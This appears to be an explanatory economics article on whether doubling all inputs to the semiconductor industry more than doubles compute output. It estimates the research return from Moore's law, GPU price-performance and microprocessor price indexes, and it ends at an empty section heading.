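# Returns to scale in the semiconductor industry: whether doubling all inputs more than doubles compute output

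## What returns to scale mean for computer chips

Returns to scale describe how a producer's output responds when every input grows by the same factor. For the semiconductor industry, the question is how much the world's supply of computing power would grow if the industry had twice the factories, workers, materials and research. Supply might double. It might grow far more than that, because research makes each chip faster while the extra factories increase the number of chips. It might also grow less, if some material or skill is too scarce to double.

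Whether doubling inputs more than doubles compute output depends on the time horizon and on which inputs double. Within a few months, existing factories limit output, and extra spending mostly raises the price of the chips they already make. Over several years, firms can build and equip new factories. Over decades, research changes what a factory can make, and the largest effects, if they exist, should appear then. Doubling the number of engineers at one factory, building a second factory for the same chip, and doubling everything including research are different changes, so a figure for one does not apply to the others.

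### How a chip is made

Making an AI chip starts with research into transistors, materials and manufacturing equipment, followed by design. Nvidia, the largest designer of AI processors, has other companies manufacture its chips. Its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names TSMC, of Taiwan, and Samsung, of South Korea, as the makers of its wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are formed. Once a design is final (the "tape-out"), the manufacturer turns it into masks, patterned plates that carry the image of each layer of the circuit. In a factory known as a fab, lithography machines print those images onto the wafer with light, and other machines etch and deposit material between printings. TSMC, Intel, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron all order lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. Advanced packaging then joins the processor to stacks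 of high-bandwidth memory, which Nvidia buys from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung. Subcontractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test the final product. TSMC also makes masks and tests and packages chips, according to edgar.tools' *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd*. Heise online's *Chip manufacturing* calculates that about 85 percent of TSMC's revenue comes from making chips and most of the rest from packaging.

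Each of these companies does research. Nvidia has roughly 42,000 employees, 31,000 of whom work in research and development. ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, according to its *Strategic report*. Doubling the industry's research would therefore mean doubling it at designers, manufacturers and toolmakers.

### Doubling one input or all of them

A production function F gives the output a producer can obtain from each combination of inputs. Output is Y = F(K, L), where K is capital (fabs and machines) and L is labour. Returns to scale are constant if doubling both K and L exactly doubles Y, increasing if Y more than doubles, and decreasing if Y less than doubles.

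Adding more of a single input does not test returns to scale. Suppose that Y = K^0.7 × L^0.3, where Y is output, K is machines and L is workers. Doubling the machines alone multiplies output by 2^0.7, or about 1.62, because the same technicians must look after twice as much equipment. Doubling the workforce alone multiplies output by about 1.23, and doubling both exactly doubles it. A producer can thus face diminishing returns to each input and still have constant returns to scale. A chipmaker that hires engineers without buying tools will see output per engineer fall for reasons unrelated to scale. The test must also use total quantities, because, as Jones (2004) points out in *Growth and Ideas*, the same function seems to have increasing returns when it is rewritten with capital per worker in place of total capital.

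Businesses usually speak of "economies of scale", meaning a lower cost per unit, and unit cost depends partly on input prices. A large buyer may get wafers at a discount, which lowers its unit cost even though each wafer yields no more chips than before. But if every chipmaker orders twice as many lithography machines, the price of a machine may rise, and spending on machines would then more than double. Someone who looked only at spending would infer decreasing returns even if the factories had constant returns.

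### Copying a fab

The usual case for constant returns is the replication argument, which Jones illustrates with chips. If a chipmaker builds a second factory identical to the first, with the same materials and identical workers, the second should be as productive as the first, so output doubles.

This assumes that a firm can copy a fab, which is hard. Intel's experience is the best-known evidence. In *Achieving high microprocessor manufacturing output*, the Intel engineer Gasser (1998) reviewed the company's older 1-micrometre process and found that engineers' uncontrolled changes could limit output while a process moved from development into mass production. Intel responded with a rule called "Copy Exactly!", under which each new fab reproduces what the development fab has learned. Gasser reports that output improved on three later processes. In *Copy Exactly* (2024), a talk published by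 the Stanford entrepreneurship programme STVP, an Intel leader says that the copying extends to the paint, the tiles and the air conditioning, and concedes that it "drives a lot of our people nuts" because they would rather tune their own plant. The historian Lécuyer describes the standardised factories as part of a wider overhaul. By 1985, competition from Japanese firms that were better at production threatened Intel's survival, and the reforms brought it level with them by the early 1990s. Intel still says that it transfers its process technologies identically from a central development fab to each factory.

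So a disciplined firm can, with effort, come close to replicating a fab. It is less clear how much of Intel's gain came from copying, because the company was changing many other things in the same years. One company's success in adding a fab also does not show that the world could double its fabs at once, since the new ones would compete with the old ones for scarce machines and trained staff.

### Why ideas break the proportion

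A second fab needs new machines and workers, but it can use the same chip design as the first. Economists call the design non-rival because one factory's use of it leaves just as much for the others. A lithography machine is rival because it can't process one wafer while it is processing another. Paul Romer built a theory of economic growth on this distinction in 1990. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, sets out the theory's central step in two lines of algebra.

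Let A stand for the stock of knowledge and X for all the rival inputs, so that Y = F(A, X). The replication argument holds that for any multiple m greater than 1,

F(A, mX) = mY.

The knowledge A appears unchanged on the left, because the new factories use the old designs. As long as better knowledge is of any use at all, it follows that

F(mA, mX) > mY.

Constant returns to machines, workers and materials imply increasing returns when ideas are also counted as an input. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI and computing, makes the same argument about economies in general: doubling people and capital doubles output with current technology, and doubling the number of researchers also speeds up improvements to that technology.

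In a hypothetical example, a firm spends $1 billion designing a chip and $1,000 making each one. A million chips cost it $2 billion, or $2,000 each. Two million cost $3 billion, or $1,500 each, because the firm pays for the design only once. If it also spends another $1 billion improving the design, its total spending doubles to $4 billion, and it gets twice as many chips, each better than before.

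Spreading an idea takes work, since someone has to print the blueprint and a team may have to study the design for months before it can run production. Jones treats both as rival inputs. A scientist who has learned the design can work in only one place at a time, so doubling production means doubling the scientists too. Intel's difficulties fit this description well, since Intel could send its recipe anywhere but not the people who understood it. Jones notes that ideas can also be restricted by patents or lost altogether, as Roman concrete was. TSMC faces a legal restriction too, because the designs it manufactures belong to its customers and it cannot sell them to anyone else. This limits total output less than it might seem, because an owner can order the same design from as many suitable fabs as will take the work.

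The inequality shows that returns to scale are increasing, but not how strongly. That depends on how much chips improve when the industry does more research.

### Chips times performance per chip

To put a number on it, split compute output into quantity and quality. Let N be the number of chips the industry makes in a year and Q the performance of each one in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second, the arithmetic steps that AI and scientific programs consist of. Compute output is then

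C = N × Q.

If production can be replicated, doubling the fabs, staff and materials doubles the number of chips, from N to 2N. Research raises Q, the performance of each chip. Forethought's research note *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) makes a similar distinction between the physical production of chips and chip technology, meaning the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML.

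The quantity that matters for Q is the research return, r: the number of times performance doubles, in the long run, for each doubling of research. Its meaning is easiest to see in a standard equation for technical progress, which Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, apply to the whole economy. For chips it reads

growth rate of Q = c × R^λ × Q^(−β).

R, the effective research input, is research spending divided by the wage of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire. The constant c only sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly progress responds to more research done at the same time, and it falls below 1 when parallel teams partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly proportional improvements get harder as chips get better.

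If the industry holds R steady for t years, starting from performance Q₀, the equation has the solution

Q^β = Q₀^β + cβR^λ × t.

Doubling R for good multiplies the last term by 2^λ. As the years pass, that term comes to dwarf the starting value. Q^β ends up 2^λ times as high as it would otherwise have been, and Q itself 2^(λ/β) times as high. The ratio λ/β is r. Since the number of chips has doubled as well, permanently doubling everything eventually multiplies compute output by

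2 × 2^r = 2^(1+r).

If research achieved nothing, r would be 0 and doubling all inputs would only double output. Output would quadruple if r were 1 and rise 64-fold if r were 5. Forethought cites a value of roughly 5 for chip technology, and much of the dispute is about that figure.

The full effect can take a long time to arrive, especially when r is large. If λ = 1, performance depends on the total research the industry has ever done. Suppose the industry has built up the equivalent of 20 years of research at the current rate, then doubles both its factories and its rate of research overnight, with r = 5. Five years later it has 30 years' worth of accumulated research, instead of the 25 it would have had anyway. That is 1.2 times as much, and 1.2^5 is about 2.5, so with twice the factories, compute output is about 5 times what it would have been. The multiple is about 15 after 20 years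 and about 41 after a century. An industry whose research was already growing would approach the limit faster, because its old research would make up a shrinking share of the total. The eventual multiple of 64 applies to the very distant future, so it is a poor forecast for the decade after a doubling. The example also leaves out the time firms need to build a fab or bring a design to market.

The formula depends on three assumptions. One is that production has constant returns, which fails if the industry cannot double some input. If doubling the physical inputs multiplies the number of chips by 2^b, compute output rises by a factor of 2^(b+r), where r measures returns to research. Returns are increasing if b + r exceeds 1. Erdil and Besiroglu use Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' estimate that r is about 0.32 for the American economy as a whole, and find that b need only exceed 0.68. If r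 for chips is above 1, returns are increasing even if extra fabs add little output, so a production bottleneck would reduce the gain in compute, but returns could still be increasing.

The formula also holds only if r stays constant as chips improve, so that each doubling of research brings the same proportional improvement as the last. But Forethought expects r to fall as the easier improvements run out and chips approach physical limits.

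The remaining assumption is that chip research alone produces the gains in Q. Chip designers also use better software, and toolmakers draw on optics and chemistry from outside the industry. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) allows for this with a growth model that links sectors in a network, where research in one raises the productivity of research in another. An estimate that attributes all the gains to chip research will put r too high if much of the improvement came from outside the industry.

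### What to count as output

Measuring any of this requires a choice of what to count, and each of the usual candidates misses something.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers | Silicon discs processed in a year | How many working chips each wafer gives, and how good they are |
| Transistors | Electronic switches made in a year | How fast they run, how much power they draw and how well a design employs them |
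| FLOP/s | Peak arithmetic speed of all the chips made | Memory and network speed, the precision of the arithmetic, and idle time |
| FLOP/s per dollar (price-performance) | Performance that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys | How many dollars buyers spend, and so the total amount of computing |
| Revenue | Money that customers pay | How much of a change is price and how much is quantity |

Total FLOP/s is the closest measure of compute output as defined above. Wafer counts are easier to find in company accounts, but a wafer of car controllers counts the same as a wafer of AI processors. TSMC made 12,682 different products with 305 distinct technologies for 534 customers in 2025, according to its *Company Profile*. Its *Quarterly Management Report* (2026) shows that wafer shipments (converted to the 12-inch size) rose 16 percent, from 12.91 million in 2024 to 15.02 million in 2025. The operating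 profits and margins in the same document imply that revenue rose about 32 percent in Taiwan dollars. Revenue per wafer therefore rose about 13 percent, but these figures don't show whether customers got more computing from each wafer or just paid more for it.

Revenue is even harder to interpret at Nvidia. NVIDIA (2026) reported sales of $215.9 billion for its 2026 fiscal year, up 65 percent, with a gross margin of 71.1 percent, so the direct cost of the goods was less than a third of revenue. A wide margin is unsurprising in an industry built on ideas. Jones shows that under constant returns to rival inputs, paying each input the value of what it adds uses up the whole output and leaves nothing for whoever came up with the design, so the design's owner has to charge more than production costs. A chip shortage would also widen the margin. In either case, a change in the margin changes both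 revenue and FLOP/s per dollar, even if the factories make exactly the same chips.

Inputs raise the same difficulty. ASML sold 327 lithography machines in 2025, 91 fewer than the year before according to heise online, but its sales rose by almost 16 percent because more of the machines were advanced models. Whether chipmakers bought more equipment than in 2024 therefore depends on whether we count the machines or add up their value.

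Research can also raise the number of chips, which blurs the division between N and Q. According to ASML, one of its current machines processes 230 wafers an hour, compared with 160 for an earlier one, so a fab with the same number of machines can print 44 percent more wafers. Compute output can be calculated as chips times FLOP/s per chip, which counts the faster machine as more chips, or as the dollars buyers spend times FLOP/s per dollar, which counts it as cheaper computing. Both methods are sound, but mixing them counts the same improvement twice. An r estimated from FLOP/s per dollar already includes the extra wafers, so it has to multiply inflation-adjusted dollars rather than the number of chips.

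## How much computing improves when chip research doubles

The best-known figures on chip research give a research return, r, of about 5, calculated by dividing the growth rate of chip performance by the growth rate of research. In the long run, each doubling of research has come with about five doublings of performance, a 32-fold improvement. This estimate needs careful interpretation, because economists have used the same figures to show that ideas for better chips are getting much harder to find.

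### The law of motion

The division follows from the equation for technical progress in the previous section. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, call it the Jones law of motion, after the economist Charles Jones, and write it with slightly different letters:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ.

A is the level of the technology, which for chips means either performance (Q in the previous section) or price-performance. I is research input (R earlier), and θ (theta) replaces the constant c.

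The left-hand side is a proportional rate, such as 35 percent a year. Going from 1,000 transistors on a chip to 2,000 therefore counts as the same amount of progress as going from 1 billion to 2 billion. The constant θ converts units of research into a rate and drops out of the calculation of r.

The term A^(−β) describes how much harder further improvement gets as the technology advances. If β is 0.2, each doubling of performance cuts the yearly growth rate from a fixed amount of research by about 13 percent, because 2^(−0.2) is about 0.87. If β is 1, each doubling halves the growth rate. If β is 0, a constant research staff can keep performance growing at a constant rate forever, as many growth models assume, including Romer's 1990 model.

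If λ in the last term, I^λ, is 1, doubling research doubles the rate of progress. If duplicated work lowers λ to 0.4, doubling research raises that rate by only 32 percent.

Now suppose that research grows at a constant rate for a long time. Performance settles into constant growth too. If performance grew too fast, the difficulty of further progress would rise faster than research could make up for it, and growth would slow. If performance grew too slowly, research would get ahead of the difficulty and growth would pick up. On the steady path between them, the growth rate of A is constant, so the right-hand side of the equation must be constant as well. The factor I^λ rises at λ times the growth rate of I, while A^(−β) shrinks at β times the growth rate of A. The two have to cancel:

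λ × growth rate of I = β × growth rate of A.

Rearranging gives

r = λ/β = growth rate of A ÷ growth rate of I.

Erdil and his co-authors call this division the "naive method". It needs just two numbers, but they recommend it only for rough estimates. It is exact when both series grow at constant rates and can mislead when they don't, especially if λ is small.

### Moore's law from 1971 to 2014

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) supplies both numbers for chips. The paper examines whether a constant number of researchers can keep a technology improving at a constant rate. Its leading example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a processor chip doubles about every two years. A working paper of the same title (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) sets out the data.

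They measured output by the number of transistors on a processor. Doubling every two years corresponds to growth of 35 percent a year, compounded continuously (about 41 percent from one year to the next). They applied this rate to the whole period from 1971 to 2014, reasoning that any recent slowdown would only strengthen their conclusion.

To measure research input, Bloom and his co-authors collected the research and development spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of chip equipment from around the world, among them Intel, Motorola, Texas Instruments and Samsung. Conglomerates such as IBM and Toshiba also did research unrelated to chips, so the economists used American patent records to estimate how much of their research concerned semiconductors. They included firms that have since faded, such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor, because leaving them out would understate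 early research and overstate its later growth. Intel, for instance, accounted for only 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971.

They then calculated the effective research input by dividing each year's spending by a skilled wage, measured as the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. If a company's research budget and wages both double, its effective research input stays the same. Spending on equipment counts as the number of researchers the same money would have hired. In principle, the method also allows for a shortage of talent, because if firms have to hire less able people and pay them less, each new recruit adds less to the total.

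Measured this way, research rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, or 6.8 percent a year, while transistor counts kept doubling at the same pace. Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as the technology's growth rate divided by research input. Because the growth rate stayed flat, research productivity fell 18-fold, halving about every ten years. If it had stayed constant, the growth rate would also have risen 18-fold, and transistor counts would have been doubling about every 40 days by 2014.

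Dividing the two growth rates gives r:

35 percent ÷ 6.8 percent ≈ 5.1.

The working paper does the same division with the numerator and denominator swapped. It rounds the fall in research productivity to 7 percent a year, assumes that λ is 1, and obtains β = 7/35 = 0.2. Its appendix repeats the calculation with λ at 0.75. Research productivity then falls by 5.1 percent a year, which makes β about 0.15, so r = 0.75/0.15 is still about 5. The choice of λ does not affect r because β changes in proportion to λ.

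The result depends on which research is counted. The working paper reports several versions, and the last column of this table divides 35 percent by the yearly fall in each.

| Research counted | Rise in research, 1971–2014 | Yearly fall in research productivity | Implied r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| Each firm's research, weighted by the share of its patents in semiconductors | 8-fold | 4.8% | 7.3 |
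| The same, with conglomerates and newer memory-chip firms at half weight | 11-fold | 5.6% | 6.3 |
| All research by chip firms, with conglomerates and newer memory-chip firms at half weight | 26-fold | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| Intel alone, weighted by patents | 347-fold | 13.6% | 2.6 |

The figure for Intel is a poor guide to the industry. Intel was tiny in 1971, and its research grew mostly because it took over a larger share of the work. In the other versions, r is between 4.6 and 7.3, far above 1.

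### One set of figures, two conclusions

Bloom and his co-authors concluded that ideas are getting harder to find, and chips were their clearest case. That is consistent with an r of 5, which means that doubling research much more than doubles performance. Over the 43 years, transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research doubled about 4 times. Each doubling of the transistor count raised the research needed to keep up the pace by only about 15 percent, but over 21 doublings that compounded to roughly 18-fold.

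In the law of motion, ideas get harder to find if β is greater than 0, and doubling research more than doubles performance if β is less than λ. If λ is 1, both are true for any β between 0 and 1, and the estimate of 0.2 is well inside that range.

Whether chip research has become "harder" also depends on the unit used to measure improvement. A team of 1,000 researchers in 2014 achieved about an eighteenth of the yearly percentage improvement that a team of the same size achieved in 1971. But its chip had about 3 million times as many transistors, so the team added more than 150,000 times as many transistors to a chip each year. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the paper, objects to the word "harder" for this reason. The writer counts 25 doublings in density since the early 1970s and is not surprised that the next one takes 25 times as much research, since it adds tens of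 millions of times as much density as the first did. The writer adds that exponential growth isn't the natural thing to expect just because it is easy to write into a model.

Bloom and colleagues found it puzzling that research productivity fell so quickly in the economy's fastest-growing sector, and asked why firms kept investing in it. They concluded that returns to research diminish less sharply for chips than for anything else they studied. Research productivity fell quickly because demand for better chips from many industries made research grow quickly.

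Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, took the argument further in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*. He said he had made an early version of the analysis about ten years before, mainly with data from Intel and the large chip manufacturers. By his account, computing per dollar improved a million-fold over the period that Bloom and his co-authors studied, while the research workforce grew 18-fold. A million-fold gain is about 20 doublings, close to the 21 in their paper, which counts transistors instead of computing per dollar. Shulman puts the ratio at "four to five doublings of compute per doubling of labor inputs".

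The ratio matters to Shulman because computers might one day do the research. If twice as much computing could run twice as many AI researchers, each as good as a human one, the research workforce would double each time computing did. By the 18-fold figure, the industry would need only about a fifth of a doubling of its workforce to offset the extra difficulty. With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, research would proceed 2 × 0.87, or about 1.7, times as fast, and the next doubling of computing would take about 57 percent as long as the last. If β were greater than λ, each doubling would take longer than the one before.

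Shulman's argument requires computing to be able to replace the inputs that research needs, and any input it can't replace will eventually hold the process back. He thought the ratio had fallen somewhat as Moore's law slowed, but by less than people might suppose, because the growth of research had slowed too. He expected the fastest effects to come from better software, which can run on existing chips, whereas a better chip design helps only the chips made after it. The historical ratio therefore supports only one step of his argument, that difficulty has risen much more slowly than performance.

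### An estimate from graphics processors

Transistor counts measure computing only indirectly. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, a study of how fast AI might advance, Tom Davidson instead estimated r from price-performance, the amount of computing that a dollar buys. He focused particularly on graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that most AI systems run on.

Davidson took his spending figures from Bloom and his co-authors, choosing one of their versions that uses patents to identify semiconductor research. He extended the figures beyond 2015 using recent growth rates and adjusted them for inflation. He then compared growth in cumulative spending with growth in FLOP/s per dollar.

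This section uses a running total of research because, when λ is 1, performance depends on all the research done so far, as in the previous section's example. Once the starting level of the technology has become negligible, A is proportional to that total raised to the power 1/β. Each doubling of accumulated research therefore brings 1/β doublings of performance, which equals r when λ is 1. Erdil and his co-authors derive a similar formula that allows for other values of λ.

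When research grows at a steady rate, the running total grows at the same rate, and both methods give the same r. But Davidson reports that growth in yearly chip research spending, after inflation, has slowed from about 10 percent a year to about 4 percent. Dividing the recent growth of GPU price-performance by 4 percent would give an r of about 7, which is too high because some of the recent progress came from the faster build-up of research in earlier decades. The running total was still growing by 5.4 percent a year.

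| Period | r | Yearly growth of FLOP/s per dollar | Yearly growth of accumulated research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs only, 2006 to 2022 | 5.2 | 28% | 5.4% |
| 2008 to 2018 | 4.3 | 23% | 5.4% |
| 1970 to 2008 | 7.1 | 61% | 8.5% |
| 1970 to 2018 | 6.7 | 53% | 7.9% |

Davidson chose 5.2, the GPU figure, as his central estimate. He thought the true value could be higher if returns went back to their long-run level, or lower if they had worsened since 2018. In his model, r also declines as chips approach physical limits. He describes the numbers in this part of the study as "wild guesses informed by weakly relevant empirical data".

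The result depends on which GPUs are included. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, the source of Davidson's GPU data, covers 470 models released between 2006 and 2021. Across all of them, FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.5 years, equivalent to the 28 percent in the table. It doubled every 2.95 years for the top models and every 2.07 years for those typically used in machine-learning research. Dividing the corresponding growth rates by the same 5.4 percent growth in research gives an r of about 4.4 for the top models and 6.2 for the machine-learning ones. Price-performance has since risen faster, by about 49 percent a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*.

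Transistor counts and GPU prices both lead to a figure near 5. This agreement is reassuring, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because both estimates use the same research spending data, so any error in those data affects both. The estimates also adjust spending differently, with Davidson correcting for consumer prices and Bloom and his co-authors correcting for wages. If skilled wages rise faster than prices, correcting for prices makes research seem to grow faster, which makes r smaller. The closeness of 5.1 and 5.2 is therefore partly coincidence.

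### Chips and other fields

An r of 5 is exceptional. The working paper also estimates β for farm crops, listed American companies and the whole economy, with λ set to 1 in each case, so r is 1 divided by β.

| Field | Measure of output | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | Transistors per chip | 0.2 | 5 |
| Listed companies | Sales | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Listed companies | Employment | 1.8 | 0.6 |
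| American economy | Productivity | 3.4 | 0.3 |
| Soybeans | Yield | 3.8 to 6.3 | 0.16 to 0.26 |
| Wheat | Yield | 3.7 to 6.8 | 0.15 to 0.27 |
| Corn | Yield | 4.5 to 7.2 | 0.14 to 0.22 |

The crop ranges come from counting research in two ways. For the whole economy, β is 3.4, so r is about 0.29, close to the 0.32 that Erdil and Besiroglu used in their model of economic growth. With r at 0.32, doubling research eventually raises the economy's productivity by 25 percent. The same doubling raises corn yields by 10 to 17 percent and multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by 32.

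Corn shows why a fall in research productivity is a poor guide to r. Research productivity for corn fell by between 6.2 and 9.9 percent a year from 1969 to 2009, similar to the 6.8 percent for chips. Breeders had to increase their research at roughly the same rate as chipmakers, but the estimates imply that corn yields grew by only about 1.4 percent a year, a twenty-fifth of the growth rate for chips.

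Davidson made a similar estimate for AI software, measuring efficiency by how much less computing is needed to reach a given result. He estimated that efficiency doubles about 1.25 times for each doubling of accumulated research, though he considered the data much less certain than the hardware data. By these estimates, doubling research improves chips much more than it improves AI software.

Comparisons between fields need care because r counts doublings of whatever quantity the researcher has chosen. Transistor density quadruples when engineers halve the width and spacing of the features on a chip. If we measured progress by the fineness of those features, the same research and the same chips would give half as many doublings, and r would be about 2.5. For compute output, the sensible measure is the computing that a chip performs or that a dollar buys, which is a reason to prefer Davidson's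 data to transistor counts.

### How fast the gains arrive

A research return of 5 says how large the gain will be in the end and nothing about when it will come. Consider an industry on a steady path, with performance growing at a rate g. At some moment it doubles its research for good, and research then goes on growing at the old rate from the new, higher level. Solving the law of motion with and without the doubling, and comparing the two, gives the number of extra doublings of performance after t years:

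extra doublings = log₂[1 + (2^λ − 1)(1 − e^(−βgt))] ÷ β.

When t is 0, the bracket equals 1 and there is no gain. As t grows, e^(−βgt) shrinks towards 0, so the bracket approaches 2^λ and the gain approaches λ/β, which is r.

Two hypothetical industries each have a g of 35 percent a year, as for Moore's law. The first has λ = 1 and β = 0.2. The second has λ = 0.4 and β = 0.08, so its researchers duplicate more of each other's work, but the difficulty of improving its technology rises more slowly. Both have an r of 5.

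| Years after research doubles | Extra doublings, λ = 1 and β = 0.2 | Extra doublings, λ = 0.4 and β = 0.08 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 2.9 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 4.1 | 2.3 |
| In the limit | 5 | 5 |

After ten years, the industry with λ = 1 has chips about 7.7 times as good as it would otherwise have had. The industry with λ = 0.4 has chips about 2.6 times as good. Both are heading for a factor of 32. (The example in the previous section was slower still, with a gain of about 2.5 times after five years at λ = 1, because there research stayed flat after the doubling.)

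Doubling research immediately raises the growth rate from 35 percent a year to 70 in the industry with λ = 1, but only to about 46 in the industry with λ = 0.4. Growth then falls back towards 35 percent as the better chips become harder to improve. This takes a long time in both industries, and longer when β is small. The term e^(−βgt) halves about every 10 years when β is 0.2 and about every 25 years when β is 0.08. A low β therefore delays much of the gain from more research, although it also makes the eventual gain large.

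We can't tell from the Moore's law data which of these industries is the real one. In both, performance grows by 35 percent a year while research grows by 7 percent, so the historical record looks the same. Erdil and his co-authors point out that the law of motion has three unknowns (θ, λ and β), and that determining them takes at least four observations of the technology, even with noiseless data. Even many observations along a steady path help little, because they all give the same ratio.

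Other evidence suggests that λ is below 1. Erdil and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of earlier studies, in which adding more research at one time had fairly strongly diminishing returns. Bloom and his co-authors chose λ = 1 for convenience, noting that economists do not agree on a value and that the wage adjustment already allows for less talented recruits. They also thought duplication would matter less when research expands gradually, as it did in the chip industry, but accepted that it could well matter if research doubled within a single year. The example assumes such a sudden doubling, so its λ = 1 column probably shows too fast a response.

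Davidson's model has the same lag. He guessed that spending on chip research could grow by 17 percent a year if governments and companies came to see AI as enormously valuable. With r at 5.2, price-performance would eventually grow by 88 percent a year, doubling about every nine months. But he calculated that it would take more than ten years to reach that rate, because the running total of research would take time to catch up with the faster spending. A lower λ would lengthen the wait.

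## Whether the research estimate measures what it claims

The estimate that r is about 5 comes from dividing 35 percent yearly growth in transistor counts by 6.8 percent yearly growth in research. Measuring output or research differently gives a different answer. The estimate also assumes that chip research caused all the improvement in chips between 1971 and 2014.

### Transistors and speed

Doubling the number of transistors on a chip doesn't necessarily double its speed. Until the early 2000s, each new generation of processors ran at a higher clock speed, performing more basic steps per second. When the heat became too hard to remove, Intel stopped raising the clock speed and instead put several cores on each chip, which helps only when software can split its work among them.

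In *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?*, Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) extended earlier work by Unni Pillai on desktop processors' scores on the SPEC benchmarks, standard tests that imitate ordinary computing tasks. They report that scores rose 60 percent a year from 1990 to 2000, 41 percent a year from 2000 to 2004 and 29 percent a year from 2004 to 2013. Converted to continuously compounded rates, to match the 35 percent for transistors, these are 47, 34 and 25 percent. Dividing each by 6.8 percent, the growth rate of research, gives an r of 6.9, 5.1 and 3.7. Research did not grow at the same rate in every period, but holding its growth rate fixed isolates the effect of changing the output measure.

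Manufacturing costs give other estimates of r. Flamm (2021), in *Measuring Moore's Law*, explains that each new process node made the smallest feature on a chip 30 percent narrower, which halved the area of silicon that a transistor needed. The cost of processing a given area of silicon stayed about the same over long periods because manufacturers offset more expensive processing by moving to larger wafers. The cost of a transistor therefore halved with each node, roughly every three years until the mid-1990s and every two years after that until 2014. Transistors per dollar of manufacturing cost grew by 23 percent a year in the earlier period and 35 percent in the later one, which gives r values of 3.4 and 5.1. Transistors per chip can grow faster than transistors per dollar because a larger chip holds more transistors but also uses more silicon.

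### The dispute over microprocessor prices

Price indexes for microprocessors differ widely, even though a quality-adjusted index seems the natural measure of output because buyers care about computing per dollar. From 2009 to 2013, the official American producer price index fell by only 6 percent a year, while Byrne and colleagues estimate that the true fall was 42 percent a year.

The official index follows the price of the same chip from one period to the next. This works if old chips get cheaper when better ones appear, as they once did. Intel cut the posted price of every desktop chip it launched in 2000 and 2001 within a year. It did so for about 60 percent of the chips it launched between 2004 and 2009, and for about 20 percent of later ones. If Intel launches a faster chip at the old price and doesn't change its existing prices, the official index does not move, although buyers get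 more for their money. Nobody outside Intel knows whether customers paid the posted prices or got private discounts.

Byrne and colleagues instead built a hedonic index, which compares chips by estimating what buyers pay for quality. For each pair of neighbouring years, they regressed the logarithm of a chip's price on the logarithm of its SPEC score and a marker for the later year. The coefficient on the marker gives the change in price for a chip of constant performance. Their preferred version uses only prices from early in a chip's life, before the posted price can diverge from what buyers actually pay. They also tried replacing the SPEC score with technical characteristics such as clock speed and memory.

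| Price index | Yearly fall, 2000–2004 | Yearly fall, 2004–2009 | Yearly fall, 2009–2013 | r implied by 2009–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 48% | 26% | 6% | 0.9 |
| SPEC score, early prices | 42% | 46% | 42% | 8.0 |
| SPEC score, all posted prices | 40% | 42% | 27% | 4.6 |
| Technical characteristics, early prices | 41% | 18% | 14% | 2.2 |
| Technical characteristics, all posted prices | 41% | 25% | 12% | 1.9 |

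The last column converts each price fall into continuous growth in quality per dollar and divides it by 6.8 percent. Correcting for general inflation of 2 percent a year would add about 0.3 to each value. Economists studying the same company's chips over the same four years could therefore get an r below 1 or an r of 8.

Flamm agrees with the estimates that show prices falling more slowly. His own index for Intel's desktop processors uses detailed characteristics and includes retail prices that customers actually paid. It shows a marked slowdown in the price decline, as do prices for memory chips and for custom chips from contract manufacturers. He concludes that the finding that prices kept falling as fast as before is most likely caused by variables missing from the regression. Characteristics such as memory size affect what a chip costs to make as well as how fast it runs, so a benchmark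 score alone can't replace them. He also finds that a few characteristics explain 99 percent of the variation in benchmark scores, but that their importance differs greatly between benchmarks.

Byrne and colleagues counter that the index based on characteristics implies no improvement in chip quality between 2010 and 2013. The index closely tracks clock speed, which had levelled off even though SPEC scores kept rising. When they included both chip characteristics and SPEC scores in one regression, the results were inconclusive. The SPEC score had a significant positive effect in slightly under half of the year pairs.

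The research estimate is better supported than the official index. The average posted price of newly launched chips fell 11 percent a year between 2000 and 2013, with no sign of slowing late in the period. The new chips were also faster, so the price of a given amount of performance must have fallen by more than 11 percent a year.

But a 42 percent fall is too large to use as a measure of compute output. In the hedonic regressions for 2009 to 2013, a chip that was 10 percent faster sold for about 28 percent more. The index values speed at what buyers pay for it, so it rises by more than speed does. A cruder calculation avoids this problem by using speed directly. If speed rose 29 percent a year and launch prices fell 11 percent, speed per dollar grew by about 37 percent a year, compounded continuously, and r is about 5.5. This calculation mixes slightly different periods and covers desktop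 processors, not the GPUs that run AI. Still, the result is close to the headline estimate and doesn't depend on the disputed hedonic regressions.

### Whose research counts

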